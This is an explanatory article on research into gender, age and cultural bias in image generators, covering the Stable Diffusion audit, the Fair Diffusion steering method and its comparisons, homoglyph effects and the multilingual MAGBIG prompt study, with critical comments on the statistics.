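# Fair Diffusion and hessian.AI's research on social bias in image generators

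## The research group and its audit of Stable Diffusion

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. A prompt such as "A photo of the face of a nurse" gives an occupation but no gender, age or skin colour, yet the person in the picture will appear to have all three. A single picture proves little, but over hundreds of pictures a model may show nearly every nurse as a woman and nearly every engineer as a man. Researchers call a lopsided pattern of this kind a social bias.

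A group around the computer scientist Kristian Kersting in Darmstadt, Germany, has published a series of studies on social bias in image generators. *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024) examines the openly available model Stable Diffusion for gender bias in occupations. It also proposes a remedy, Fair Diffusion, which steers the model towards proportions that the user chooses.

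Felix Friedrich, the lead author, was Kersting's doctoral student from 2021 to 2025 at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) and at hessian.AI, the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence. He has since moved to Meta's research laboratory FAIR in Montreal, according to his website, *Felix Friedrich*. Kersting is a professor at TU Darmstadt, a founder of hessian.AI and the head of a department at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), according to DFKI's *Kristian Kersting appointed AAAI Fellow*. The three institutions share staff, and four of the audit's seven authors listed at least two of them as affiliations. Some also listed LAION, the organisation behind the training data that the audit examines.

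### The parts of a text-to-image model

The audit examined Stable Diffusion v1.5, which has three parts that can each carry a bias. One is the training data, LAION-5B, a collection of captioned images that LAION gathered from the web. The audit used the English-language portion of this collection.

The second part is the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers that direct the image generation. Stable Diffusion's encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and texts to give a picture and a fitting description similar numerical representations. CLIP also has an image encoder, but Stable Diffusion does not use it.

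The image generator is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise, estimates the noise in the current picture, subtracts a little of it, and repeats this until a clear picture remains. At each step it makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and shifts the picture in the direction in which they differ. The guidance scale sets the strength of this shift. A skew in the finished pictures may come from the training images, from CLIP's encoding of the word "nurse", or from how the generator turns both into a face.

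### Equal proportions and the fair boundary

Friedrich and colleagues call an output fair if each group appears equally often. Their formal definition is statistical parity, P(x, y=1 | a=1) = P(x, y=1 | a=0), where x is an image, y its label (an occupation, for instance) and a the protected attribute. For generated images this means P(a) = 1/|a|, where |a| is the number of groups, so each of two genders should appear in half the images and each of three age groups in a third. They allow a deviation of 4 percentage points either way, so an occupation lies within the "fair boundary" if women make up between 46% and 54% of its images. They allow this tolerance because a two-way split ignores the spectrum of gender and because the birth rate is slightly unequal.

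The standard of equal shares is a choice about values and doesn't depend on who actually holds a job. A generator that matched the workforce of a country where nine nurses in ten are women would fail it badly. The researchers accept that other standards are legitimate, including national occupation statistics. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024), a later study of prompts in several languages, defends equal shares on the ground that a general-purpose model with users all over the world has no single population to match. That seems a reasonable default for such a model. It is less compelling for a tool with a known audience and purpose, where the researchers themselves want users to take the context into account.

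### FairFace and the binary label

The group had two million pictures, too many to label by hand, so it used FairFace, a classifier that assigns each face a perceived gender, "male" or "female", and an age group. In the multilingual study, the researchers checked FairFace's reliability by generating 250 pictures of varied people with Stable Diffusion v1.5 and having users of a labelling platform classify them. FairFace agreed with these raters in 93.2% of cases, at a similar rate across the categories of appearance. On the Chicago Face Database, about 2,000 photographs of people who had stated their own gender, its label matched the stated gender 97.3% of the time.

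These are good figures, but a 4-point band is narrow compared with a 7% rate of disagreement. If every disagreement is a classifier error and errors are equally likely for both groups, a set of pictures with 10% women would appear to have about 15%. Such errors make strong skews look somewhat milder, but they cannot make a balanced set look skewed.

The larger limitation is that FairFace labels faces only as "male" or "female", and does so from appearance, which does not determine a person's gender. The authors acknowledge this and call for better data. In the multilingual study, they add that they apply the classifier only to generated pictures of people who do not exist. That defence does not apply to the audit of Stable Diffusion, where FairFace also labelled photographs from the web, many of them of real people.

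### The audit, step by step

The researchers put each of about 150 occupations into the sentence "A photo of the face of a ...". They first used these sentences to search LAION-5B. CLIP scored how well each image matched the sentence, and every image with a similarity above 0.27, a threshold they had set by trial, counted as a picture of that occupation. The search returned 1.83 million images. They then gave the same sentences to Stable Diffusion v1.5 as prompts and generated 250 pictures per occupation, about 37,500 in all. They labelled both sets with FairFace to find the share of women for each occupation in the training data and in the output.

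In a first look at four fields, the researchers found fewer women in the training images for science and engineering and more in those for arts and caregiving. The fields are rough categories that they picked by hand. "Science" includes clerks and claims appraisers, and "caregiving" includes coaches and dentists. The main analysis uses the full list of occupations, so it does not depend on these categories.

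CLIP needed a different test because it is an encoder, which produces numbers instead of pictures. The researchers used the image Embedding Association Test, which Steed and Caliskan published in 2021. It takes pictures of men and women, and pictures that represent two ideas, such as science and arts. For each person, it computes the average similarity to the science pictures minus the average similarity to the arts pictures. The effect size d is the men's mean score minus the women's, divided by the standard deviation across all the people. To get a p-value, the test reshuffles the people into two arbitrary groups of the same size and counts how often the difference is larger than the real one.

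With 40 pictures per gender, men were more closely associated with science and women with arts (d = 0.63, p = 0.003). The effects were similar for engineering versus caregiving (d = 0.57, p = 0.005) and career versus family (d = 0.58, p = 0.01). All three effects are moderate and would rarely arise by chance.

The group also compared White men with Black women and found much larger effect sizes (d): 1.48 for science and arts, 1.57 for engineering and caregiving, and 0.99 for career and family. It concluded that skin colour amplifies the gender bias. The evidence for this is weak. Each test used three pictures per group, and six pictures can be split into two equal groups in only 20 ways, so the p-value moves in steps of 0.05 and cannot fall below about 0.05. The reported p-values are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1. The group describes all its results as highly significant, but the last is not by its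 own threshold. With groups of equal size, d cannot exceed 2, and six pictures can get near that limit by chance. The comparison also changes gender and skin colour together, so it cannot separate their effects.

The test is also only indirect evidence of bias in Stable Diffusion. It runs pictures through CLIP's image encoder, but Stable Diffusion contains only CLIP's text encoder, which processes the prompt. OpenAI trained the two encoders to produce similar outputs for an image and its caption, so a bias in one makes a matching bias in the other likely.

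### What the comparison found

Women and men were far from equally represented in both the training images and the generated ones. In the training data, 64 of the occupations leaned female and 86 leaned male. The researchers analysed the two groups separately because their leanings nearly cancel when combined, which puts the overall average within the fair boundary. In each group, the median occupation was outside the boundary in LAION-5B and further outside it in Stable Diffusion's output.

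The researchers then compared the share of women in the generated images with the share in the training data for each occupation. If the two were within 4 percentage points, they called the bias reflected. Otherwise, they called it amplified if the generated images were further from equal proportions than the training data, and mitigated if they were closer. Bias was amplified for 56% of occupations, reflected for 22% and mitigated for 22%. *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, contains the same figures.

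Results varied by occupation. For "coach", the output matched the training data. Pictures of a "designer" were less skewed than the training images, though still outside the fair boundary. The skew for "aide" also shrank but reversed, so the gender in the minority in the training images became the majority in the output. "Dishwasher" mostly produced pictures of kitchen appliances.

Some of this is chance. If a generator showed women and men with equal probability, the share of women in a sample of 250 pictures would have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 250), or 3.2 percentage points. The 4-point band extends only about 1.3 standard deviations to either side, so this generator would fall outside the fair boundary for roughly a fifth of occupations, around 30 of the 150, which makes a result near the boundary weak evidence about any single occupation.

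Chance does not explain the main result, however. Random error raises a share about as often as it lowers it, so it should produce similar numbers of amplified and mitigated occupations. The audit's percentages correspond to 84 amplified and 33 mitigated. Where the training data are already balanced, any error counts as a move away from balance, but only about 5% of the occupations were in that position. The gap between the training images and the output is real, but this does not establish whether the model causes it.

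### Does the model amplify the bias?

A model learns to imitate its training data, so it is odd that it would exaggerate the data's biases. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked for an explanation in the captions. People tend to mention gender in captions when it is unexpected. Among training images of mechanics, captions specified gender for 68% of the images showing women and 30% of those showing men. The model therefore learns to associate many images of female mechanics with the words "female mechanic". A test prompt that says only "mechanic" draws on what the model learned from captions that don't mention gender, and the images with those captions show a higher proportion of men than the training images of mechanics overall.

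They tested this on 62 occupations with four prompts, generating 500 pictures per occupation and prompt. They measured amplification as the output's distance from 50% women minus the training data's distance from 50%, in percentage points. At first they compared the output with a random sample of training images whose captions mentioned the occupation; on average, 59.5% of these captions named a gender. They then made the comparison fairer by dropping captions that name a gender, by choosing the captions closest in wording to the prompt, and finally by doing both. The table gives their average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 over all four prompts. It also gives their result for version 1.5 with "A photo of the face of a ...", the combination of model and prompt that the Darmstadt group used.

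| Training images in the comparison | Version 1.4, four prompts | Version 1.5, Darmstadt prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Caption mentions the occupation | 12.57 | 10.87 |
| No gender in the caption | 8.66 | 6.76 |
| Caption worded like the prompt | 6.76 | 4.01 |
| Both conditions | 4.35 | 1.55 |

When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. Most of the apparent effect came from the mismatch between captions and prompts. But "A portrait photo of a ..." still gave 7 to 9 points of amplification under the strictest matching, and they do not explain why.

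The objection does not apply directly to the Darmstadt audit because, as Seshadri and colleagues point out, Friedrich's group selected training images by their similarity to the prompt and ignored the captions. This probably helps in one respect, since the search favours images that resemble a plain portrait of the occupation. But a photograph captioned "female mechanic" can still pass the similarity threshold and count towards the training share for "mechanic". The audit therefore does not show how many of its 84 amplified occupations would still be amplified after the correction. The correction cut the other team's figure by six-sevenths with the same model and prompt, and I would expect it to remove a good part of the 56% too.

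The Darmstadt researchers acknowledge that their search relied on CLIP, which their own test had found to be biased. If CLIP places pictures of men closer to "engineer", the search returns too many men, the training data look more skewed than they are, and the audit understates amplification. This error would work against their conclusion, and they kept the similarity threshold low to limit it. They also note that the results included many stock photos and that LAION-5B represents neither the world nor the whole internet.

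Two studies from 2025 add evidence on this question but do not settle it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 200 million people in an older and smaller LAION collection. They then checked how well the share of women among images captioned with a given word predicts the share in Stable Diffusion's pictures for that word. A straight-line fit accounted for 63% to 64% of the variation in versions 1.1 and 1.4, so the data clearly matter a great deal. But a good fit does not rule out amplification, because a model that doubled every modest imbalance would also produce a straight line, only a steeper one. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues leave open whether the remaining variation comes from subtler patterns in the data or from the model.

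In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) changed only the settings used to generate pictures from a trained model. In small models that they had trained on data with a known bias, a low guidance scale produced less bias than the data contained, and a high one produced more. When they asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of denoising steps, the share of pictures that fitted the male stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. This 3.8-point spread is almost as large as the margin that separates "reflected" from "amplified" in the Darmstadt audit. They did not call the lawyer result amplification, because they considered the true share in LAION-5B too hard to estimate. This suggests that the 56% applies to Stable Diffusion v1.5 at the settings the Darmstadt group used, and other settings could well give a different number.

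Someone who types a bare prompt gets skewed output whether the captions or the generator caused the skew. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) also found limited diversity in most of the newer generators it tested. The dispute matters more for deciding where to intervene, because if captions and images explain most of the skew, better data should remove most of it. Friedrich and colleagues thought it difficult to attribute the shift to any one component, since the training images, the training objective and CLIP's representations all interact, and CLIP had learned from a different data set.

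In hessian.AI's profile of him, *Pragmatic AI for less bias and more fairness*, Friedrich calls it "virtually impossible" to train a model without biases and "incredibly difficult" to reduce them without introducing new ones. He prefers to ask where a bias does harm and how to prevent it there. Fair Diffusion fits that view because it leaves the training data and the model unchanged and intervenes during image generation.

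## Fair Diffusion: steering the generator towards chosen proportions

Fair Diffusion changes who appears in an image generator's pictures without retraining the generator. Friedrich and colleagues posted the method as a preprint in February 2023, and the journal *AI and Ethics* published the final version in August 2024. A user names an attribute, such as gender, and the proportions they want. The method then steers each picture towards one value of that attribute as the generator produces it.

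### Why intervene at the point of use

Developers can tackle bias in the training data, in the training process or in the finished model. Friedrich and colleagues chose the finished model, partly because cleaning the data had worked poorly. When researchers at OpenAI filtered the training data of their image generator GLIDE, the model stayed biased and generalised less well. Each definition of fairness would also need its own data set and its own model, which defeats the purpose of training one large model for many uses. Changing the training process takes computing power that few users have. Steering a finished model gives users some of the control otherwise held by the few organisations able to train one. The group still expects fairer models to need work on every component.

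Fair Diffusion leaves the prompt unchanged and gives the generator its instruction separately. It would be simpler to rewrite the prompt, for example by inserting "female" before "firefighter" in half of all requests. But according to the preprint, finding the right place for the word takes an understanding of language, especially when the bias is only implicit in the prompt. A small change of wording also often produces an entirely different picture.

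### From noise estimate to fair guidance

The standard way to combine a diffusion model's two noise estimates, with and without the prompt, is classifier-free guidance. If z is the noisy picture, p the encoded prompt and ε the model's noise estimate, the combined estimate is:

ε(z) + s · (ε(z, p) − ε(z))

The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt changes the estimate, and s is the guidance scale. When s = 1, the result is the estimate with the prompt. Usually s is larger, which exaggerates the prompt's effect.

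They can exaggerate its stereotypes too. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) compares the share of women at low and high guidance scales in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. Standard guidance amplified gender imbalance in all three, though not equally for male and female occupations. Fair Diffusion keeps this guidance and adds a further term, γ, called fair guidance:

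ε(z) + s · (ε(z, p) − ε(z)) + γ(z, e)

Here e is an encoded instruction such as "female person". Semantic guidance, or SEGA, is the rule for computing γ. Brack, Friedrich and colleagues developed it in *SEGA* (2023) as a general tool for editing pictures during generation. It extends Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method from Kersting's group that used an extra guidance term to suppress inappropriate content such as pornography. SEGA can add or remove any concept that a user can describe.

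SEGA starts with the concept direction, ε(z, e) − ε(z), and reverses its sign when the aim is to steer away from the concept. It keeps only the entries with the largest absolute values, multiplies them by an edit scale and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps two entries and uses a scale of 5, a hypothetical direction of (0.1, −0.8, 0.05, 0.2, 0.6) becomes (0, −4, 0, 0, 3).

Brack and colleagues found that 1% to 5% of the entries were enough. Stable Diffusion v1.5 works on a compressed picture of about 16,000 numbers, so this is a few hundred entries. Discarding the rest confines the edit to the relevant part of the picture. It also lets a user combine several edits, because different concepts mostly depend on different entries.

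Two further settings, warm-up and momentum, control the timing. During the warm-up, SEGA computes γ but does not apply it. The layout of a picture forms early, so a longer warm-up preserves more of the original composition and weakens the edit. Momentum strengthens the push on entries that the guidance keeps moving in the same direction. After each step, the new momentum is β times the old momentum plus (1 − β) times the current guidance, where β is between 0 and 1. Momentum starts building up during the warm-up, and SEGA adds a fraction of it to γ.

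### The lookup table and the random draw

Fair Diffusion intervenes when a prompt contains a term from a lookup table, such as "firefighter". The table also lists the instructions to apply, and a random draw picks the direction for each picture. With a 50/50 target, each picture is equally likely to be pushed towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. The draw doesn't depend on what the model would have produced without intervention, so some pictures that would have shown a woman are pushed towards a man.

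Anyone can fill in the table, and a provider could build it into a service so that it works automatically. But people can only list biases they already know about. Friedrich and colleagues left automatic detection to future work, and the group later tested a version guided by a language model.

A 50/50 draw gives a 50/50 result only if the edits succeed equally often in both directions. Suppose, again as an illustration, that edits towards female succeed 90% of the time and edits towards male 98% of the time, and that every failed edit leaves a person of the other perceived gender. Women then appear in 45% of all pictures through successful edits and in another 1% through failed edits towards male, for a total of 46%, which is at the edge of the fair boundary. A user who knew these success rates could compensate by drawing "female" about 54.5% of the time.

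### What the group's experiments found

The evidence that SEGA can change perceived gender comes from a user study. Brack and colleagues generated 250 portraits of "a random person", edited ten facial attributes and asked people whether each edit had worked. They counted only pictures on which a majority of raters agreed. Gender edits succeeded in all of these. The average success rate over the ten attributes was 95%, and the lowest was 82%, for baldness. With four edits at once, all four succeeded in 91% of pictures for one combination of attributes and in 76% for another, which matters to anyone who wants to vary gender, age and ethnicity together. The study used plain portraits, without the uniforms or workplaces that can push a picture towards a stereotype.

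The main test of Fair Diffusion used the roughly 150 occupations from the audit. Friedrich and colleagues regenerated the 250 pictures per occupation with the same random starting noise and settings, but added fair guidance with a 50/50 draw. They then labelled the faces with FairFace, whose limits apply here too. Fair Diffusion brought the median inside the fair boundary for both female-leaning and male-leaning occupations.

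That is a large improvement on the unmodified model, but a median gives little information about any single occupation. The researchers acknowledge that results for some occupations still varied. Part of this variation is due to chance, as in the audit, because a random draw over 250 pictures rarely splits them exactly in half.

The method also worked for age. FairFace classified most people in the unmodified model's pictures as 20–39, and few as under 20 or over 39. The researchers chose among these three groups at random with equal probability, then steered towards the chosen group and away from the other two. This brought each group's share to within 4 percentage points of a third.

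To see whether the method depended on one model, they repeated the gender test on three other models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFloyd IF, which works directly on pixels, and Paella, which builds pictures from a fixed vocabulary of image pieces. Fair Diffusion reduced the gender skew in all three.

The wording of the instruction made more difference. The researchers compared five versions, and only the one they adopted, "female person" against "male person", brought both groups of occupations inside the fair boundary. They judged that steering towards "female person" alone was nearly enough, but adding the negative instruction helped. When the negative instruction named both genders, the two instructions interfered with each other. Versions that used the words "gender" or "non-binary" also fell short, and the researchers suspect that Stable Diffusion represents these terms poorly. All four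 alternatives were still better than no guidance. Stronger settings might have improved them, but would also have changed the picture more.

Fair Diffusion can therefore only steer towards concepts that the model has learned, and it inherits the model's associations. When the group asked for "homosexual" or "gay" couples, it often got two men, and had to write "lesbian" to get two women. "Dishwasher" failed because the model generated pictures of the appliance, which has no face to edit.

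The researchers also compared Fair Diffusion with two prompt-rewriting methods that Bansal and colleagues proposed in 2022. One was to request "a female firefighter", and the other was to request a firefighter and add that anyone can be one, irrespective of gender. In the examples shown, both methods sometimes failed to change the gender and often changed the rest of the picture, while Fair Diffusion changed the person and kept the composition. But the comparison consists only of example pictures of firefighters, with no success rates.

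### Choosing the target

Users can also choose proportions other than equal shares. For example, they can set the draw to 70% women and 30% men, or enter a country's job statistics to make the pictures match its workforce. Friedrich and colleagues describe these options but used equal targets in their own experiments.

One objection to equal shares is that they misrepresent a society in which most firefighters are men. Others might think equal shares don't go far enough. An advertiser could have good reason to show mostly women for a time to draw attention to discrimination, or to change the proportions gradually so that people get used to them. The researchers hope that pictures of people in untypical jobs will encourage young people to follow their interests. But they say that they don't recommend a particular proportion or promote a political direction, and that society and politics should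 decide how to use the tool. In the preprint, they call it an open question what kind of world an AI system should reflect.

This is a fair defence of the method, but it does not remove the need for a default. If a provider fills in the lookup table, the provider makes the choice, and its users may never learn of it. The idea of a "user in control" fits someone running the model on their own computer much better than someone using a commercial product.

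The same control can also make bias worse. Someone could set the draw to 100/0 and remove women from every picture of an engineer. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge this danger and call for ways to detect malicious use, but Fair Diffusion includes none.

### How Fair Diffusion performs in other researchers' tests

Later papers on bias often use Fair Diffusion as a baseline, and most rate it well below their own methods. In *FairGen*, Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested it on a benchmark of 2,000 prompts, half of which were reserved for testing. Many of the prompts describe whole scenes, such as a construction labourer laying bricks on the foundation of a new building. Kang and colleagues also used simpler occupation prompts from an older benchmark, Stable Bias.

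*LightFair* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used short portrait prompts with occupations from the Fair Diffusion paper. Lower numbers in the table are better, but they are comparable only within a row because the two teams use different scales.

| Test | Unmodified model | Fair Diffusion | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, scene prompts, Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.734 | 0.714 | FairGen: 0.231 |
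| Gender, scene prompts, Stable Diffusion XL | 0.730 | 0.452 | FairGen: 0.267 |
| Gender, Stable Bias occupations | 0.798 | 0.523 | FairGen: 0.160 |
| Gender, portraits, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.79 | LightFair: 0.30 |
| Race, portraits, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.50 | LightFair: 0.18 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that Fair Diffusion works poorly on complex prompts, because it reduced gender bias by 34.5% on the simple prompts and by only 2.7% on the scenes. Their own table weakens this explanation, since the same scenes gave a 38% reduction on Stable Diffusion XL. The poor result on Stable Diffusion 2 may be due more to the edit strength or warm-up, which a user has to set for each model.

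Their criticism of the random draw is stronger. With a fair coin, ten pictures will include seven or more of one gender about a third of the time, even if every edit works. FairGen records earlier results for similar prompts and steers towards whichever group has been underrepresented. That should give steadier proportions, but it requires storing a numerical representation of users' prompts, which the team recognises as a privacy problem.

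The team also tried six target proportions between 0% and 100% men, the kind of flexibility that Friedrich and colleagues had promised. Fair Diffusion's average score was 0.692 (lower is better), hardly better than the unmodified model's 0.726, while FairGen scored 0.238.

All these FairGen figures need caution. The paper defines its score as the absolute difference between the actual and the target share. With a target of 50%, that difference cannot exceed 0.5, but several of the gender scores do. For the unmodified model, the scores at targets of 0% and 100% men should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.46. The ranking may still be right, but the scores cannot be the differences the paper describes. FairGen also had an advantage on the scene prompts, because the team had trained the language model that writes its steering instructions on another part of the same benchmark.

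Han and colleagues found that Fair Diffusion made gender balance slightly worse in their test, and they suggest that it over-corrected, replacing one skew with another. This is hard to reconcile with a 50/50 draw, which should produce balance however strong the edits are, as long as they work in both directions. Either most edits had no effect, or the edits for each occupation pushed in only one direction. The result also conflicts with the original experiment, which used the same version of Stable Diffusion. The most likely reason seems to be a difference in set-up.

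In *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) did not measure Fair Diffusion's balance, arguing that its results depend heavily on subjective human choices. A fixed 50/50 setting would have avoided that problem. Their own method, Fair Mapping, trains a small network that adjusts the encoded prompt, and it lowered their gender bias score for occupations from 0.447 to 0.363. With two groups, the score is how far each group's share is from half, so the larger group still made up about 86% of the pictures on average, down from 95%.

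The three teams agree more closely on image quality. Each used CLIP to score how well the images matched their prompts, and each found that Fair Diffusion's gender guidance lowered the score by 2% to 6%. Fair Mapping lowered it by 13%. Kang and colleagues also give the numbers missing from the original comparison with prompt rewriting. Fair Diffusion matched the prompt better than prompt rewriting in all three of their gender tests and gave better balance in two. On Stable Diffusion 2, prompt rewriting gave clearly better balance, with a bias score of 0.508 against Fair Diffusion's 0.714.

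Two papers differ widely on how much Fair Diffusion slows generation. Li and colleagues needed 424 seconds to generate 100 pictures with plain Stable Diffusion, 434 with Fair Mapping and 1,463 with Fair Diffusion, which is an overhead of 245% for Fair Diffusion. In Kang and colleagues' test, a run that took 12.3 hours without any intervention took 13.1 with Fair Diffusion, an overhead of 7%, and 14.9 with FairGen. Steering towards one concept and away from another raises the number of noise estimates per step from two to four, so generation would probably take about twice as long if the computer calculated them one at a time. Hardware that calculates them in parallel could be much faster.

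*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) leaves Fair Diffusion out of its main comparison. It classes Fair Diffusion among methods that modify the prompt, although leaving the prompt unchanged is one of Fair Diffusion's main features. Like Fair Diffusion, the paper's own method needs no retraining. During generation, it repeatedly checks a preview of the picture with CLIP and adjusts the encoded prompt until the preview moves towards the chosen group. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, this cut the gender imbalance score from 0.85 to 0.26. Fair Diffusion steers the picture without checking whether the person in it has changed.

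## How the language and script of a prompt change who is shown

The audit and the Fair Diffusion experiments used English prompts in the Latin alphabet. Making the same request in another language or script can change who appears in the images. The Darmstadt researchers first studied this with single letters and later with whole prompts in nine languages.

### A single letter from another script

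Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but that computers store as different characters, such as the Latin A, the Greek Α and the Cyrillic А. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced single letters in English prompts with homoglyphs, choosing words that hardly affect the meaning, and gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion v1.5 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. When the first "A" in "A city in bright sunshine" was Greek, DALL-E 2 produced cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which resembled Athens. Replacing a letter in the word "of" in "A photo of an actress" with a Korean or Arabic character shifted the faces, clothes and jewellery towards stereotypes of that culture.

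To measure the effect in Stable Diffusion, the researchers generated pictures for 30 short prompts with and without the foreign character, starting from the same noise. A separate CLIP model scored how well each picture fitted a description that named the culture, such as "a small Greek town". The Greek letter mainly changed buildings, while the Korean one strongly affected the people shown. Longer prompts can weaken the effect.

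The cause seems to be the CLIP text encoder, which gives characters from the same script similar encodings. When Struppek and colleagues took the difference between its encodings of Latin and Korean characters and added it to the encoding of an English prompt written only in Latin letters, the pictures took on Korean features. They also used a text version of the audit's association test to check whether a script's characters lie closer to words for its culture than Latin characters do. The effects were all significant, with sizes from 1.07 for African characters to 1.86 for Cyrillic ones. A multilingual version of CLIP showed no significant effect for any of the five scripts. That result comes from text encodings, so it is only indirect evidence about pictures.

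The group then retrained CLIP's text encoder to treat five homoglyphs like the Latin letters they resemble. This took 500 training steps and removed nearly all of the bias those characters caused. Image quality hardly changed, with an FID score (lower is better) of 17.05 before and 17.22 after. Struppek and colleagues also considered the effect partly useful, because both models favour Western images by default and a letter from a user's own script is one way to shift them away from that default.

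Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, extended the question to whole prompts. Native speakers translated English phrases such as "a photo of a German person", covering 171 cultural identities, into 13 other languages. The researchers generated pictures with seven models and scored each picture by its similarity to the average picture for the named identity, minus its similarity to the average picture for the prompt's language. A negative score means the language had more influence than the meaning. The average was negative for six of the seven models. In the two text encoders they examined layer by layer, the influence of the language grew towards the upper layers, which supports the Darmstadt group's explanation.

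The exception was AltDiffusion, a multilingual model. But the two Kandinsky models in the test are also described as multilingual, and their averages were negative, so multilingual training does not reliably solve the problem. It may not reduce gender bias either. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared three multilingual versions of CLIP with English-only ones and concluded that the multilingual versions had stronger gender bias, especially in languages with strongly gendered grammar. Some figures in the paper's text don't match its tables, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

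### Grammatical gender and the MAGBIG prompts

The English word "doctor" doesn't specify gender. German sorts nouns into grammatical genders and has a masculine form, "Doktor", and a feminine one, "Doktorin". By convention, speakers also use the masculine form when they don't know the person's gender or don't want to specify it, which linguists call the generic masculine. A request for a picture of a "Doktor" can therefore mean a male doctor or any doctor. Some German writers avoid the ambiguity with the gender star, "Doktor*in", which joins both forms and is meant to include people who are neither men nor women, though whether it achieves this is controversial.

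A translator turning an English prompt into German has to choose one of these forms, and the choice may affect the picture. Friedrich and colleagues built a set of prompts, MAGBIG (Multilingual Assessment of Gender Bias in Image Generation), that includes several versions of each occupation. It covers five languages with masculine and feminine nouns for people (Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish), two in which only pronouns have gender (English and Japanese), and two without grammatical gender (Chinese and Korean).

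| Version | Example | Languages | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | the face of an ambitious person | 9 | 180 |
| Direct | the face of an accountant (generic masculine where the language has one) | 9 | 1,350 |
| Indirect | the face of a person who manages finances for others as a profession | 9 | 1,350 |
| Feminine | Buchhalterin (female accountant) | 5 | 750 |
| Gender star | Buchhalter*in | German | 150 |

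These numbers, calculated from the 20 adjectives and 150 occupations in the study's description, add up to 3,780. The published total is 3,630, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The researchers wrote the prompts in English and translated them with open-source software. To keep the sentences uniform within a language, they found the longest opening that at least a third of the translations shared and forced the software to use it. Another program checked that the direct prompts contained a masculine noun. If one did not, as could happen with "maid", the translation software produced 100 alternatives and kept the most probable one that contained a masculine noun. A native speaker of each language then reviewed all the prompts, and the reviewers corrected about 10%. In German, for example, the software had translated "groundskeeper" as "Hausmeister", which is closer to "janitor",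 instead of "Platzwart". The researchers left out Russian because the translations were too poor.

The study tested the prompts on MultiFusion, AltDiffusion, MuLan, CogView4 and Lumina2. An earlier version covered only the first two. Each model had to produce 100 pictures with a visible face per prompt, and FairFace labelled the perceived gender. The reported total of more than 1.8 million pictures is 3,630 prompts times 100 pictures times five models. This seems higher than the number analysed, because not every model could handle all nine languages. MultiFusion, for example, failed in Korean and Chinese.

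### Measuring the distance from equal shares

The study again treats equal proportions as fair and measures bias as the mean absolute deviation, or MAD:

MAD = (1/|X|) · Σ |P(x) − P(a)|

X is the set of prompts, P(x) is the share of female-appearing faces for one prompt, and P(a) is the target share, which is 0.5 for two groups. If 10% of the faces for "engineer" appear female, the deviation is |0.1 − 0.5| = 0.4. The maximum deviation is 0.5, when all the faces appear to have the same gender. MAD is the average deviation over all prompts. Because deviations are absolute, a prompt with 90% female-appearing faces counts the same as one with 10%, and opposite leanings do not cancel out.

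Even an unbiased model would not score zero, because of chance. The charts include a random baseline, which Friedrich and colleagues describe as the expected score if a coin flip decided the gender in each of the 100 pictures. But according to the appendix, they simulated it with a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average absolute deviation of a normal distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation, so this baseline is about 0.08. For 100 fair coin flips, the standard deviation is only 0.05, so the baseline should be about 0.04.

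The line in the charts is therefore about twice as high as it should be. This error understates the evidence for the group's main conclusion, since any score above 0.08 is also above 0.04. But it weakens the description of scores close to the line as nearly random.

### What MAGBIG found across languages

Measured gender bias was well above the baseline in every supported language. In the earlier version of the study, adjectives produced less bias than occupations, and MultiFusion was more biased than AltDiffusion on occupations. With the same starting noise, MultiFusion produced nearly identical pictures for English "doctor" and German "Doktor", except for the person's apparent gender.

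Friedrich and colleagues found no clear relationship between the amount of bias and a language's use of grammatical gender. MultiFusion was substantially more biased in Spanish than in French, although both languages have masculine and feminine occupation nouns. Prompts in Chinese and Korean, which have no grammatical gender, also produced biased pictures.

Grammar may still affect the pictures in ways that MAD hides. Suppose that a model shows 90% women for "nurse" and 10% for "engineer" in English, which gives a MAD of 0.4. If masculine nouns in another language reduce these shares to 60% and 0%, MAD improves to 0.3, even though the overall share of women drops from 50% to 30%. MAGBIG has a similar mixture of occupations. The researchers had language models classify them, and 82 came out as stereotypically male and 68 as stereotypically female.

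An analysis in the appendix does look at direction, by counting the occupations for which most faces appeared female. With both direct and indirect prompts, MultiFusion and AltDiffusion usually produced such a majority for fewer than half of the occupations. But the count does not show how large each majority was.

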